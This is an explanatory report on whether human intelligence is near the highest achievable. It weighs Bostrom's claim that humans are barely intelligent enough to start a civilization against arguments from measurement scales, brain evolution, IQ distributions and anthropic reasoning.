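# Is human intelligence near the highest achievable? What the late start of civilization does and does not show

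## What would it mean for human intelligence to be near a ceiling?

Humans are by most measures the most intelligent animals on Earth, but whether anything could be much more intelligent is an open question. If human intelligence is near a ceiling, the most intelligent people are already close to the greatest intelligence that a brain or a machine could have. A computer or a genetically enhanced person might then outdo Einstein by a little, but no one could build a mind that surpasses Einstein's by as much as his surpassed a chimpanzee's. Most people who hope for or fear superintelligent machines assume that intelligence far above the human level is possible. If they are wrong, much of what they predict will not happen.

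The earliest fossils that most palaeontologists assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. The last interglacial, a warm period rather like the present one, lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago and was followed by an ice age. The present warm and stable period, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so the species spent some 96 per cent of its history without farms. Cities grew up in Mesopotamia between 6,000 and 5,000 years ago, and writing appeared there a little over 5,000 years ago. Some writers infer from this delay that people are only just clever enough to have started a civilization, though climate or small populations might also explain it, and then ask how much cleverer a mind could be.

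### Threshold, ceiling and gap

In this report, the *threshold* is the least intelligence with which a species can start a civilization, meaning farming, cities, writing and the accumulating technology that followed. The *ceiling* is the greatest intelligence achievable, and the *gap* is the distance between the two. *Human level* is the range of ability found among healthy living people, from ordinary to the most gifted.

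Humans started a civilization, so their intelligence lies somewhere between the threshold for doing so and the ceiling. If the gap between the two is narrow, humans are near the ceiling. If it is wide, their position depends on how far above the threshold they are. A species that only just cleared the threshold would be far below the ceiling, while one that cleared it easily might be near the ceiling or still far below it. The two questions are therefore how wide the gap is and how far above the threshold humans are, and evidence about one need not be evidence about the other.

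The greatest intelligence achievable also depends on the kind of system. Evolution had to work with neurons, a skull that fits through a birth canal and a limited supply of calories. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raised the possibility that evolved brains, in people and all other animals, have been approaching a hard physical limit. Brains altered with genes, drugs or implants could have a higher ceiling. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expected that even these would be limited by the slowness of biological processing and perhaps by brain architecture, so that beyond some point systems without a brain would be faster and more intelligent. The highest ceiling is the one for any physical system, limited only by physics and the mathematics of computation.

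The limit on what evolution can produce can't be higher than the limit on what a designer could build, because a designer could in principle copy anything that evolved. Neither can exceed the limit set by physics, because every brain is a physical system. Proving that evolution had reached its limit would therefore not show that intelligence had reached the other two. Similarly, no land animal runs much faster than a cheetah, but that limit comes from legs and muscle and doesn't apply to cars.

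### "Near", without a unit

A man 1.90 metres tall is near a ceiling of two metres, but intelligence has no comparable unit. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even people who agree that intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the view he attacks as one on which machines become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average person. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Orders of magnitude require ratios, and comparing Chalmers's two distances requires equal intervals, but people can usually only rank intelligence.

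A ranking is compatible with a great many scales. On Chalmers's definition, a number G measures a capacity if G is greater for one system than for another exactly when the one has more of the capacity. Any transformation that keeps the order therefore yields another measure of the same thing. Suppose five machines, each better than the one before, and three ways of scoring them:

| Scale | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 | Machine 5 |
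|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Logarithm of S (base 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 − 1/S | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Progress across the same series of machines is explosive on S, steady on the logarithm of S, and levels off just below a ceiling of 1 on the bottom scale. Chalmers raises this point against his own argument that intelligent machines will design ever more intelligent successors. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. His first response is to admit only measures that fit people's intuitive judgements of what counts as a large difference. That seems reasonable, but nobody has intuitions about minds well above the human level.

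Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above another can expect to win 64 per cent of the time. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) charts computer chess ratings that rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. The post concludes that exponential inputs produced only linear progress. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of d points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, or about 1.8 to 1 for 100 points, 10 to 1 for 400 and 100 to 1 for 800. If the same chart showed odds against a fixed opponent, the straight line would become an exponential curve. Whether the computers improved a little each year or explosively therefore depends on whether progress is measured in ratings or odds.

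Test scores have the opposite defect. Ord notes that AI researchers try to avoid having to define intelligence, and instead measure what fraction of a set of tasks a system can solve. That fraction can't exceed 100 per cent, so an adult who scores 98 per cent on a school arithmetic test is near the ceiling of that test, but this doesn't show that they are near a ceiling in mathematics.

The most ambitious attempt at a universal scale has a subtler form of the same problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses as its reference point the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score is the sum, over every task μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), where V(μ) is how well the agent does on the task, from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program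 that specifies it. An idealised agent called AIXI achieves the maximum score by definition, but no computer can run it exactly, so every real machine scores lower. This is about as precise as a ceiling for any physical system gets, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an agent is near that ceiling. Each extra bit of program length halves a task's weight, so one agent might score only slightly higher than another while doing better on an immense number of complicated tasks.

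Comparing what minds can do avoids the need for a unit. Genewein and colleagues do this when they describe superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. On this approach, people are near the ceiling if a mind at the ceiling could do little that the best of them could not also do with time and tools.

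A measure of what people can do with tools needs to specify the date of the tools, because people with better instruments and textbooks can do more. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. They rule this out by giving their hypothetical experts only the technology of 2010.

Tasks also have their own ceilings. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no intelligence can call a fair coin right more than half the time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Asia Times quotes, argue that many important tasks are more like calling a coin toss than playing chess. They think elections, for example, depend so much on chance that trained forecasters already predict them about as well as anyone could. Forecasting contests between people and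 machines can test this claim, but it is about particular tasks, and it could be right about elections and wrong about engineering.

### Faster, more numerous, better

There are several ways to be better at a single task. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. This comparison comes from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides minds beyond the human level along similar lines. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". For Bostrom, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind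 and qualitatively far more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

If the ceiling on quality were exactly at the level of the best living mathematician, a copy of that mathematician's mind running ten times faster would still do a year's thinking in about five weeks, and a million copies could work on a million problems at once. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, but he grants that a modest rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would bring about some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives ...". Most of the advantages they list for digital minds are also matters of speed or number,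 such as faster processing, or perfect copies that keep everything the original has learned. Of the advantages listed, a much larger working memory looks most like an improvement in quality.

Greater speed or more people can largely make up for lower quality of thought when work is easily divided. But *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person running at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. On hard problems the evidence is thin. In the discussion beneath the guide, one commenter reported, from his own count over four lists of major advances, that significant discoveries per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 while the number of scientists grew by about as much. He concluded that science cannot absorb more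 talent. A researcher on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, gave a different explanation, that the early experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do and each one since has been harder. The commenter did not post his data, and both explanations fit the pattern he described. The exchange does suggest that a million good minds might not add up to one much better mind. The question is harder to settle because, as the guide remarks, there is no obvious way to multiply quality by a given factor. For this reason, and because hardly anyone thinks that the human brain runs at the greatest possible speed, the dispute over a nearby ceiling is mostly about quality.

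### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a scale with people somewhere on it. He says nobody can rank animals such as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a horse by intelligence, because each has its own bundle of abilities. A squirrel, for example, remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less capable in other respects. Kelly describes intelligence as a space of many dimensions, with the human mind in one corner, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

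Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection more carefully. Suppose we listed every type of cognitive task, gave each a weight, and combined a system's scores into one number. The system might score 3.56 under Model X, but there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different score. They think human level is no firmer a standard, since it measures everything by what one species happens to be good at. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same complaint using chess, arguing that Magnus Carlsen looks extraordinary only compared with other people, and that it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does.

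All this is a good reason to distrust a single number for intelligence. Kelly uses it alongside the suggestion that people are near a ceiling, but it is a poor reason to believe that. When he asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?", he has to set aside his own point about dimensions, because a space with no single scale has no single maximum. There can still be a limit on each dimension. Kelly accepts such limits, and also accepts that machines have already passed people on some dimensions, including arithmetic and memory.

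The question still makes sense if one asks it about one capacity at a time. Chalmers took this approach seven years before Kelly's essay, in reply to people who doubt that general intelligence exists. He replaced intelligence with "cognitive capacity", meaning a specific ability on which one can compare two systems, such as programming or a particular kind of reasoning. For each ability, one can ask how far the best people are from the best possible performance. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper first written in 2016, considers mental simulation and pattern recognition separately and concludes that AI could improve substantially on people despite real limits to prediction.

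"Smarter" has a meaning of sorts when one mind is better than another at every capacity on the list, because that mind comes out ahead under any choice of positive weights. The quarrel between Model X and Model Y then disappears, since weights matter only when each mind is better at something. Kelly replies that each always will be, because engineers must accept trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't match specialists at their own specialities. Perhaps so, but a human being is also a generalist, and one that runs on only about twenty watts. A larger generalist could lose to every specialist and still beat a person at everything. Whether anyone can build one depends partly on how closely different abilities rise together, which Chalmers regards as an open question. Abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines.

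Humans may be near the ceiling for some abilities and far from it for others. An ordinary adult already plays noughts and crosses as well as possible, but multiplies ten-digit numbers far worse than a pocket calculator.

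## Why might humans be barely intelligent enough to start a civilization?

Many writers on AI think that humans are barely above the threshold of intelligence needed to start a civilization. Their usual argument compares two speeds and doesn't require measuring anyone's intelligence. Suppose a rain barrel fills by a millimetre a day, and an alarm sounds when the water reaches a certain mark. Anyone who checks the barrel as soon as the alarm sounds will find the water almost exactly at the mark, wherever the mark is. The water stands for a species' intelligence, the mark for the threshold, and the alarm for the start of civilization.

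Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Natural selection raised intelligence in the human line slowly, over millions of years.
2. The first species to reach the threshold starts a civilization soon afterwards.
3. Civilization then changes far faster than genes do.
4. A species that looks at itself soon after starting a civilization therefore has nearly the same inborn intelligence as when it started, which was close to the threshold.
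5. Humans started only about 12,000 years ago, so they are still close to the threshold.

Economic history illustrates the difference in speed. Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory it took about a million years for productive capacity to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after farming had begun, it took two centuries, and the world economy now grows by that amount every ninety minutes. These figures overstate the rise in the percentage growth rate, because a large economy adds the same absolute amount more quickly than a small one. Still, two centuries is only about eight generations, in which natural selection rarely changes much.

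### Where the idea came from

Versions of the idea circulated on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, some years before Bostrom's book. In her 2010 post *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon wrote that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence" to explain why people pursue their goals haphazardly, mostly out of habit and impulse. In April 2011 the writer Michael Anissimov came closer to the modern wording when he said in an interview that humans are "among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization". LessWrong readers discussed the interview under the title *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*.

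Luke Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), where he called the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker". He based this on the slowness of neurons and the limit the birth canal places on skull size, not on the timing of civilization. His claim could therefore be true even if humans are far above the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilization.

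Douglas Reay's 2012 post *How minimal is our intelligence?* reports a remark by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen that if civilization had been possible at a lower IQ, people would now face the same problems with less intelligence to solve them. On this view, it is unsurprising that the species that built civilization finds its problems hard, since a species that could solve them easily would probably have started earlier. Reay went on to dispute the idea.

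The best-known wording of this idea is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and says that they filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well adapted to it. The passage is near the end of the discussion of biological enhancement in chapter 2, on page 44 of the first edition. One online collection of quotations credits it to Bostrom's Reddit question-and-answer session, *Science AMA series* (2014), but gives a page number, 53, which fits the same passage in a later edition of the book.

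In that passage, Bostrom was arguing that genetic selection could produce people more intelligent than anyone who has yet lived. In the book, the famous line is a supporting remark, and he doesn't explain the reasoning behind it there. *SRG 4*, a guide to the chapter from the reading group that produced *Superintelligence 5*, summarises the claim about genetic selection but leaves out the line.

In *How intelligent are we?* (2018), the pseudonymous blogger bternarytau argues that human intelligence evolved gradually, so its evolution was unlikely to finish exactly when civilization started. Brains like a rat's took about 50 million years to evolve into brains like a chimpanzee's, with major structural changes along the way. Getting from there to the human brain took only about 5 million years and minor changes. On this account, humans are at their present level because civilization then developed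 faster than evolution could raise intelligence, which might otherwise have kept rising.

bternarytau concludes that whatever intelligence a species observes in itself from within a civilization is roughly the minimum for starting one. That is too general. A civilization a million years old would have had time to evolve, or to redesign its own brains, and its members might be far above the threshold. The conclusion applies only to young civilizations, though the human one is certainly young.

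### A worked example

If brain volume in the human line grew at a constant percentage rate from about 350 to 1,400 cubic centimetres over 5 million years, it grew by about 0.000028 per cent a year. Over 12,000 years, that adds 0.33 per cent, or a little under 5 cubic centimetres. The brains of healthy adults alive today differ by several hundred cubic centimetres.

Brains in the human line stayed not much larger than an ape's for the first few million years after the split from the chimpanzee line. Most of the growth came in roughly the last two million years, so the right-hand column below assumes that brain volume tripled in two million years.

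| Time since reaching the threshold | Growth if volume rose fourfold in 5 million years | Growth if volume tripled in 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 years | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 300,000 years | 8.7% | 18% |
| 1 million years | 32% | 73% |

On either assumption, the growth since farming began is under 1 per cent. But these are long-run averages, and selection can act much faster for short periods. There have been about 430 generations of 28 years since farming began. If selection had raised inborn intelligence by only 0.005 of a standard deviation per generation, far too little for anybody to notice, the total gain would be about two standard deviations, or some 30 IQ points. So the example makes a large genetic change since farming began look unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

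A bigger problem is that brain volume is not the same as intelligence. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a person's. Neanderthals, whose brains were on average at least as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, never founded a city. Ability may also rise very steeply with volume over some ranges. Bostrom himself writes, at the opening of *Superintelligence*, that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" led to a great leap in cognitive ability. If so, a small change in volume could come with a large change in ability. The calculation does show that 12,000 years is very short compared with the time over which brains grew.

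The argument also concerns only inborn ability. According to *SRG 4*, average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. That is far too fast for genes to explain. Researchers disagree about the causes, but they may include better nutrition, less lead in the blood and smaller families. A well-fed, well-schooled adult today may therefore be further above the threshold than the genes of the first farmers would suggest.

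### Did civilization start promptly, and was the climb gradual?

If people were able to start a civilization long before they did, and their intelligence kept rising, they could now be well above the threshold for starting one. The lower rows of the table give a rough idea of how much brains might grow during such a delay.

The delay before civilization began is the obvious reason to doubt that humans started it as soon as they were intelligent enough. Reay attributes the timing mainly to climate and to crops that farmers could store for several years. He sees no reason to think that people 100,000 years ago would have started much sooner even if they had carried every gene variant that affects IQ today.

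The evolutionary neurobiologist Mark Changizi hypothesizes that language, music and writing developed culturally into forms that suited existing brains. He describes the biological lead of humans over other apes as "relatively meager", which sounds like Bostrom's view. But if culture needed a long time to develop those forms, human brains were ready well before civilization began, and people need not have been at the minimum intelligence required when they started it.

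The argument also requires intelligence to have risen gradually. A species whose intelligence rises one unit at a time will pass a threshold of 100 by a unit at most, whereas one that rises in jumps of 30 could land almost anywhere between 100 and 130. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* cites the biologist John Maynard Smith for the view that human intelligence came from an evolutionary discontinuity, with language at its centre, and does not lie on the scale of primate cleverness. If that is right, the fact that humans were the first species to cross the threshold is only weak evidence of how far past it they landed.

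The science-fiction writer David Brin (2017) also thinks that humans made a leap, and his reasons are ecological. He argues that a species that grew clever slowly would have ruined its land before it understood ecology, leaving too little to support a major industrial civilization. Humans got from the edge of sapience to spaceflight while much of the planet was still in decent shape, so he infers that their mental growth was almost exponential. But knowledge can build up quickly in brains that hardly change, and the claim that civilization moves much faster than genes is already part of the argument he opposes. Rapid progress after the start is therefore weak evidence that the brain made a leap.

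### Is there one threshold?

The argument requires a single threshold of intelligence for civilization. Kelly's objection that nobody can rank animals on one scale of intelligence applies here, because a civilization might depend on several abilities that evolved separately. Reay lists some that might have been missing earlier, such as attention span and the capacity to obey written laws or live as a specialist in a hierarchy, though he finds no evidence that any were missing.

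Suppose a species needs a score of 100 on each of three abilities to start a civilization. It has 160 for language and 140 for planning, but only 99 for living peacefully among strangers. When that last score reaches 100, civilization becomes possible, and the species has the bare minimum of one ability and far more than it needs of the other two. Humans might likewise be only just sociable enough for cities but much better at abstract reasoning than cities require. The last missing condition might also be something other than a mental ability, such as a denser population or a wild grass worth planting.

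A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* asked how Anissimov could know anything about the minimum intelligence needed for civilization from a sample of one. Civilizations arose independently in the Old World and the Americas, but one species built them all. Another reader replied that *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis*, the Neanderthals and several other relatives never started a civilization, and that this is also evidence about the minimum.

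These failures are some evidence of where the threshold lies. If *Homo erectus* did not start a civilization because it was not intelligent enough, the threshold is above *Homo erectus*, but it could be anywhere from just above *Homo erectus* to just below modern humans. The Neanderthals are harder to interpret. They made spears and axes, seem to have cared for their wounded, and may have been as intelligent as *Homo sapiens*. If they were, starting a civilization took more than intelligence, and a species' failure to start one is poor evidence that it wasn't intelligent enough.

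### The average and the most gifted few

The same reader objected that even people well below average intelligence can speak, and that outliers seem to make most major advances. If a civilization depends on a few unusual people, a species less intelligent than humans on average could start one as soon as it produced its first few geniuses.

The usual reply is that a population's average intelligence determines how often it produces geniuses. Intelligence in a representative population follows a bell curve, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* notes, and no natural law fixes the middle of the curve at the best possible place. A small shift in the average greatly changes the share of people at the extremes. IQ tests put today's average at 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The table shows how many people in a population of five million, a plausible figure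 for the whole world on the eve of farming, would score above 145 if the average were lower and the spread the same.

| Average of the population | Share above 145 | People above 145 among five million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 740 | about 6,750 |
| 85 | 1 in 32,000 | about 160 |
| 70 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 or 2 |

A fall of 15 points in the average makes such people more than forty times rarer, and a fall of 30 points leaves almost none. Real distributions don't follow the bell curve exactly so far from the middle, so the last row is only a rough guide, but such people clearly become rarer as the average falls. Most people also have to be able to learn what the gifted few invent, because a method of storing grain is little use if only its inventor understands it.

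The most gifted people may have mattered less for the first farming than for later science. Reay cites research suggesting that animals partly domesticated themselves, because those bold enough to approach human camps got first choice of the discarded food. Replanting seeds seems to have been mainly deliberate, but many ordinary people could have thought of it. To the extent that ordinary people started farming, average intelligence mattered directly, and the objection from outliers is much weaker.

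One weakness of the reply is that the number of gifted people depends on the spread of intelligence and the size of the population as well as on the average. A population with an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 20 would have the same share of people above 145 as today's population does. With the usual standard deviation of 15, it would need to be about 43 times as large as a population with an average of 100 to produce as many people above 145. The average needed to start a civilization could therefore be lower for a large, well-connected population than for scattered bands, who would seldom hear of one another's inventions.

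## Does the least intelligence needed for civilization tell us the greatest possible?

Even if humans are only just above the threshold for starting a civilization, that would put no upper limit on intelligence. The chemistry of dry wood makes it catch fire at roughly 300 °C, but we can't work out from this how hot a blast furnace can get, because that depends on the furnace's fuel, air supply and lining.

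The least intelligence needed for civilization depends on what farming and cities demand. Farmers have to keep back seed grain through a hungry winter, and city people have to live among strangers. The greatest possible intelligence depends on biology in the case of brains, and on physics and computation in the case of machines. Either could have been different without the other. If wild wheat had been harder to grow, starting a civilization might have taken more intelligence, but the speed of nerve signals, which probably limits what brains can do, would have been the same.

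If humans are barely above the threshold for civilization, there is one less reason to suspect that they are near the upper limit of intelligence. The present level would show where that limit is if human intelligence had stopped rising because it could rise no further. But if civilization began while intelligence was still rising, the present level depends on when civilization began, not on where the limit is.

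### Chalmers on limits in intelligence space

Chalmers considers a nearby ceiling as an objection to his own argument that human-level machines would soon lead to better ones. He says an opponent might claim that humans are at a "limit point in intelligence space", the space of possible minds. Humans might be as intelligent as any system could be. They might instead be at a local maximum, where more intelligent minds are possible but there is no easy path to them from minds like ours. Or more intelligent minds might be reachable in principle, but people's capacity to create intelligence happens to run out at exactly the human level. Chalmers doesn't find any of these very plausible in advance, but he thinks his readers should keep them in mind.

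Physics and the principles of computation may well limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to those limits, and he thinks it "would be surprising" if evolution had recently hit or approached an upper bound.

If human intelligence were near the maximum, the timing alone would not be surprising, even though nervous systems are more than 500 million years old and *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000. Only a species above the threshold for civilization can ask about the timing, and if that threshold were just below the maximum, any species that asked would find that its ancestors had arrived there recently. It would be surprising, though, if the least intelligence needed for civilization were almost the same as the greatest possible.

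The computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of Chalmers's most sceptical critics, conceded that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible, according to Chalmers's 2012 reply to 26 commentaries. McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, still argued that superintelligence is unlikely. The two views are consistent if the ceiling is modestly above human intelligence. Chalmers thinks this would be surprising too, because the space of possible computations is vast and evolution has explored it without a plan. He admits that he has no conclusive argument.

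A local maximum is a more serious possibility, because evolution works by small changes, which can't cross a valley. One of Chalmers's two reasons for doubting that it would stop progress is that the space has an enormous number of dimensions, so a path upwards might lead in many directions. Suppose that at some level spot each direction is equally likely to slope up or down, independently of the others. The chance of being stuck is then a half with one direction, about one in a thousand with ten, and less than one in 10^30 with a hundred. Real directions aren't independent, though, since a larger brain also needs more energy, so these figures greatly overstate how easy it is to escape.

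His other reason is that designers aren't limited to hill-climbing by small steps. They can identify a promising design some distance from the current one and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". For example, the nerve fibres in the human eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the cells. Evolution can't easily rewire the human eye by small steps that each leave a working eye, but an engineer designing a camera can put the wires at the back. Chalmers allows that some designs may be out of reach of both methods, but he thinks the two together would get far beyond ordinary human abilities.

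Evolution also doesn't select for intelligence as such. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that natural selection often doesn't favor improvements in intelligence because they use more energy or delay maturity. The human brain could therefore be at a local maximum for leaving descendants while small changes to it would still increase intelligence.

### How much of a coincidence would it be?

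We can estimate how much of a coincidence it would be if the greatest possible intelligence (the ceiling) were close to the least needed for civilization (the threshold). Let R be the ceiling divided by the threshold, assuming for now that intelligence has a scale on which such a ratio makes sense. Someone with no idea how large R is might use a log-uniform distribution, which treats every tenfold range as equally likely, so that R is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. The chance that the ceiling is less than twice the threshold is then log 2 ÷ log 1,000,000, or 0.301 ÷ 6, which is about 5 per cent.

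If R can't exceed 10, the same calculation gives 0.301 ÷ 1, or 30 per cent. Changing the assumed upper limit therefore changes the result sixfold, and nobody knows the true limit.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the threshold and the ceiling are unrelated. But they might be close together for a reason, for example if a single step, such as gaining language, took a species from below the threshold to nearly the ceiling. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such a reason exists, and that otherwise the ratio is log-uniform up to a million. The chance of a low ceiling is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24 per cent.

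| Distribution of R | Chance that the ceiling is less than twice the threshold | The same, with a 20% chance that they coincide for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000,000 | 5% | 24% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000 | 10% | 28% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 10 | 30% | 44% |
| Uniform, 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 20% |

The bottom row assumes equal chances for each unit of R instead of for each tenfold range, which makes the chance of a low ceiling about one in a million. Even in that row, the probability in the right-hand column is 20 per cent. Once someone takes seriously a reason for the least intelligence needed for civilization and the greatest possible to coincide, most of the probability of a low ceiling comes from that reason, unless the range of R is small. Only someone who is sure that no such reason exists can call a low ceiling an unlikely coincidence without examining the proposed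 reasons.

The probability depends on the scale as much as on the range. Suppose a second researcher replaces every score with its sixth root. Both researchers still rank all minds in the same order, but a ratio of a million becomes a ratio of 10, and the chance that the ceiling is less than twice the threshold rises from 5 to 30 per cent. This is because "twice" on the second scale means 64 times on the first. With no agreed scale, there is no reason to prefer the 5 per cent figure to the 30 per cent one.

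These calculations measure the ceiling from the least intelligence needed for civilization, but the case for a distant ceiling hardly changes if humans are well above that threshold. If humans are at ten times the threshold, and the ceiling is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from the human level to a million times the threshold, the chance that it is less than twice the human level is 0.301 ÷ 5, or about 6 per cent.

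Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with unrelated astronomical periods. Only 38 of the half-lives, or 1.3 per cent, were within a factor of ten of the Earth's year. The share was 6 per cent for the 1.3-second rotation of the first pulsar discovered, and 0.5 per cent for the Sun's 230-million-year orbit of the galaxy. So near matches between independent quantities are rare when the quantities can vary widely, as half-lives do, over more than fifty powers of ten. We have no comparable data on the limits of intelligence. The least intelligence needed for civilization and the greatest possible also have more in common than a half-life and an orbital period, because both are levels of intelligence.

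### Is the recent start of civilization itself evidence?

The start of civilization could still change these odds if it was more likely under one kind of ceiling than the other. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the ceiling is near divided by its probability if the ceiling is far.

The recent start of farming is about equally likely whether the limit on intelligence is near the human level or far above it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The first farmers had to be intelligent enough to farm, and whether a brain could be ten times or a million times better than theirs did not affect whether they were. Someone who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the limit is near the human level before learning when farming began should still think the chance is about 5 per cent afterwards.

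The claim that humans are close to the threshold is slightly different evidence. Humans must be close to the threshold if the ceiling is just above it, but they could have evolved well past it before they began farming if the ceiling is far away. Suppose a species with plenty of room above it has a 50 per cent chance of starting its civilization while still close to the threshold. Finding humans there then doubles the odds of a near ceiling, which raises a probability of 5 per cent to nearly 10 and one of 24 per cent to 39. If culture changes so much faster than genes that the chance is 90 per cent, the same probabilities rise only to 5.5 and 26 per cent.

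Humans being near the minimum intelligence needed for civilization can only raise the probability that the maximum is low, and the increase is small if civilizations usually start soon after a species reaches that minimum. So if the speed of cultural change is a good explanation for why humans are near the minimum, being near it is almost no evidence about the maximum.

### If a low ceiling makes civilizations rare

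The mere existence of a civilization might be strong evidence that the ceiling for evolved brains is well above the threshold for civilization. If the ceiling were only just above the threshold, a species would need nearly everything to go right before it could farm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilizations arise on one in ten planets with life if the ceiling is high, and on one in a thousand if it is low. A civilization on Earth would then be a hundred times more likely under a high ceiling, and a 24 per cent chance of a low ceiling would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

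But people can only look back on a history that produced people. Shulman and Bostrom examine this observation selection effect while asking whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers could produce it too. Under the hypothesis they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop such brains. Under Hard Intelligence, evolving them takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Under both hypotheses, every evolved civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

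Whether the existence of humans is evidence then depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with an example. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers to which you belong. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if tails, only one person in a hundred is, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes the probability of heads 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so tails is a hundred times more likely than heads before you know your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten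 rooms cancels this advantage, making heads and tails equally likely.

These rules give different answers for the invented planets. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with all evolved intelligent beings as the group, everyone in the group lives on a planet where a civilization arose, whether the ceiling is high or low. The existence of humans is therefore no evidence about the ceiling, and the probability of a low ceiling stays at 24 per cent. A high ceiling would produce a hundred times as many observers like us, which counts as evidence for it under the Self-Indication Assumption, and the probability of a low ceiling falls to 0.3 per cent.

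Shulman and Bostrom point out that under the Self-Indication Assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must end up certain of it. They expect some readers to object to drawing strong conclusions about the world from so little. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but he thinks worries about complexity and observer effects make the argument from evolution secondary.

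Whitmire rejects the claim that our own existence can't be evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter had argued that life on Earth exists whether life begins easily or with difficulty, so the probability of the evidence is 1 either way. Whitmire objects that, by the same reasoning, someone who has just seen a coin land heads three times could learn nothing about the coin, because the three heads have happened whether or not it is fair. The probability should be the one that held before the evidence arrived. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), a paper on estimates of the number of civilizations in the galaxy, accepts this objection.

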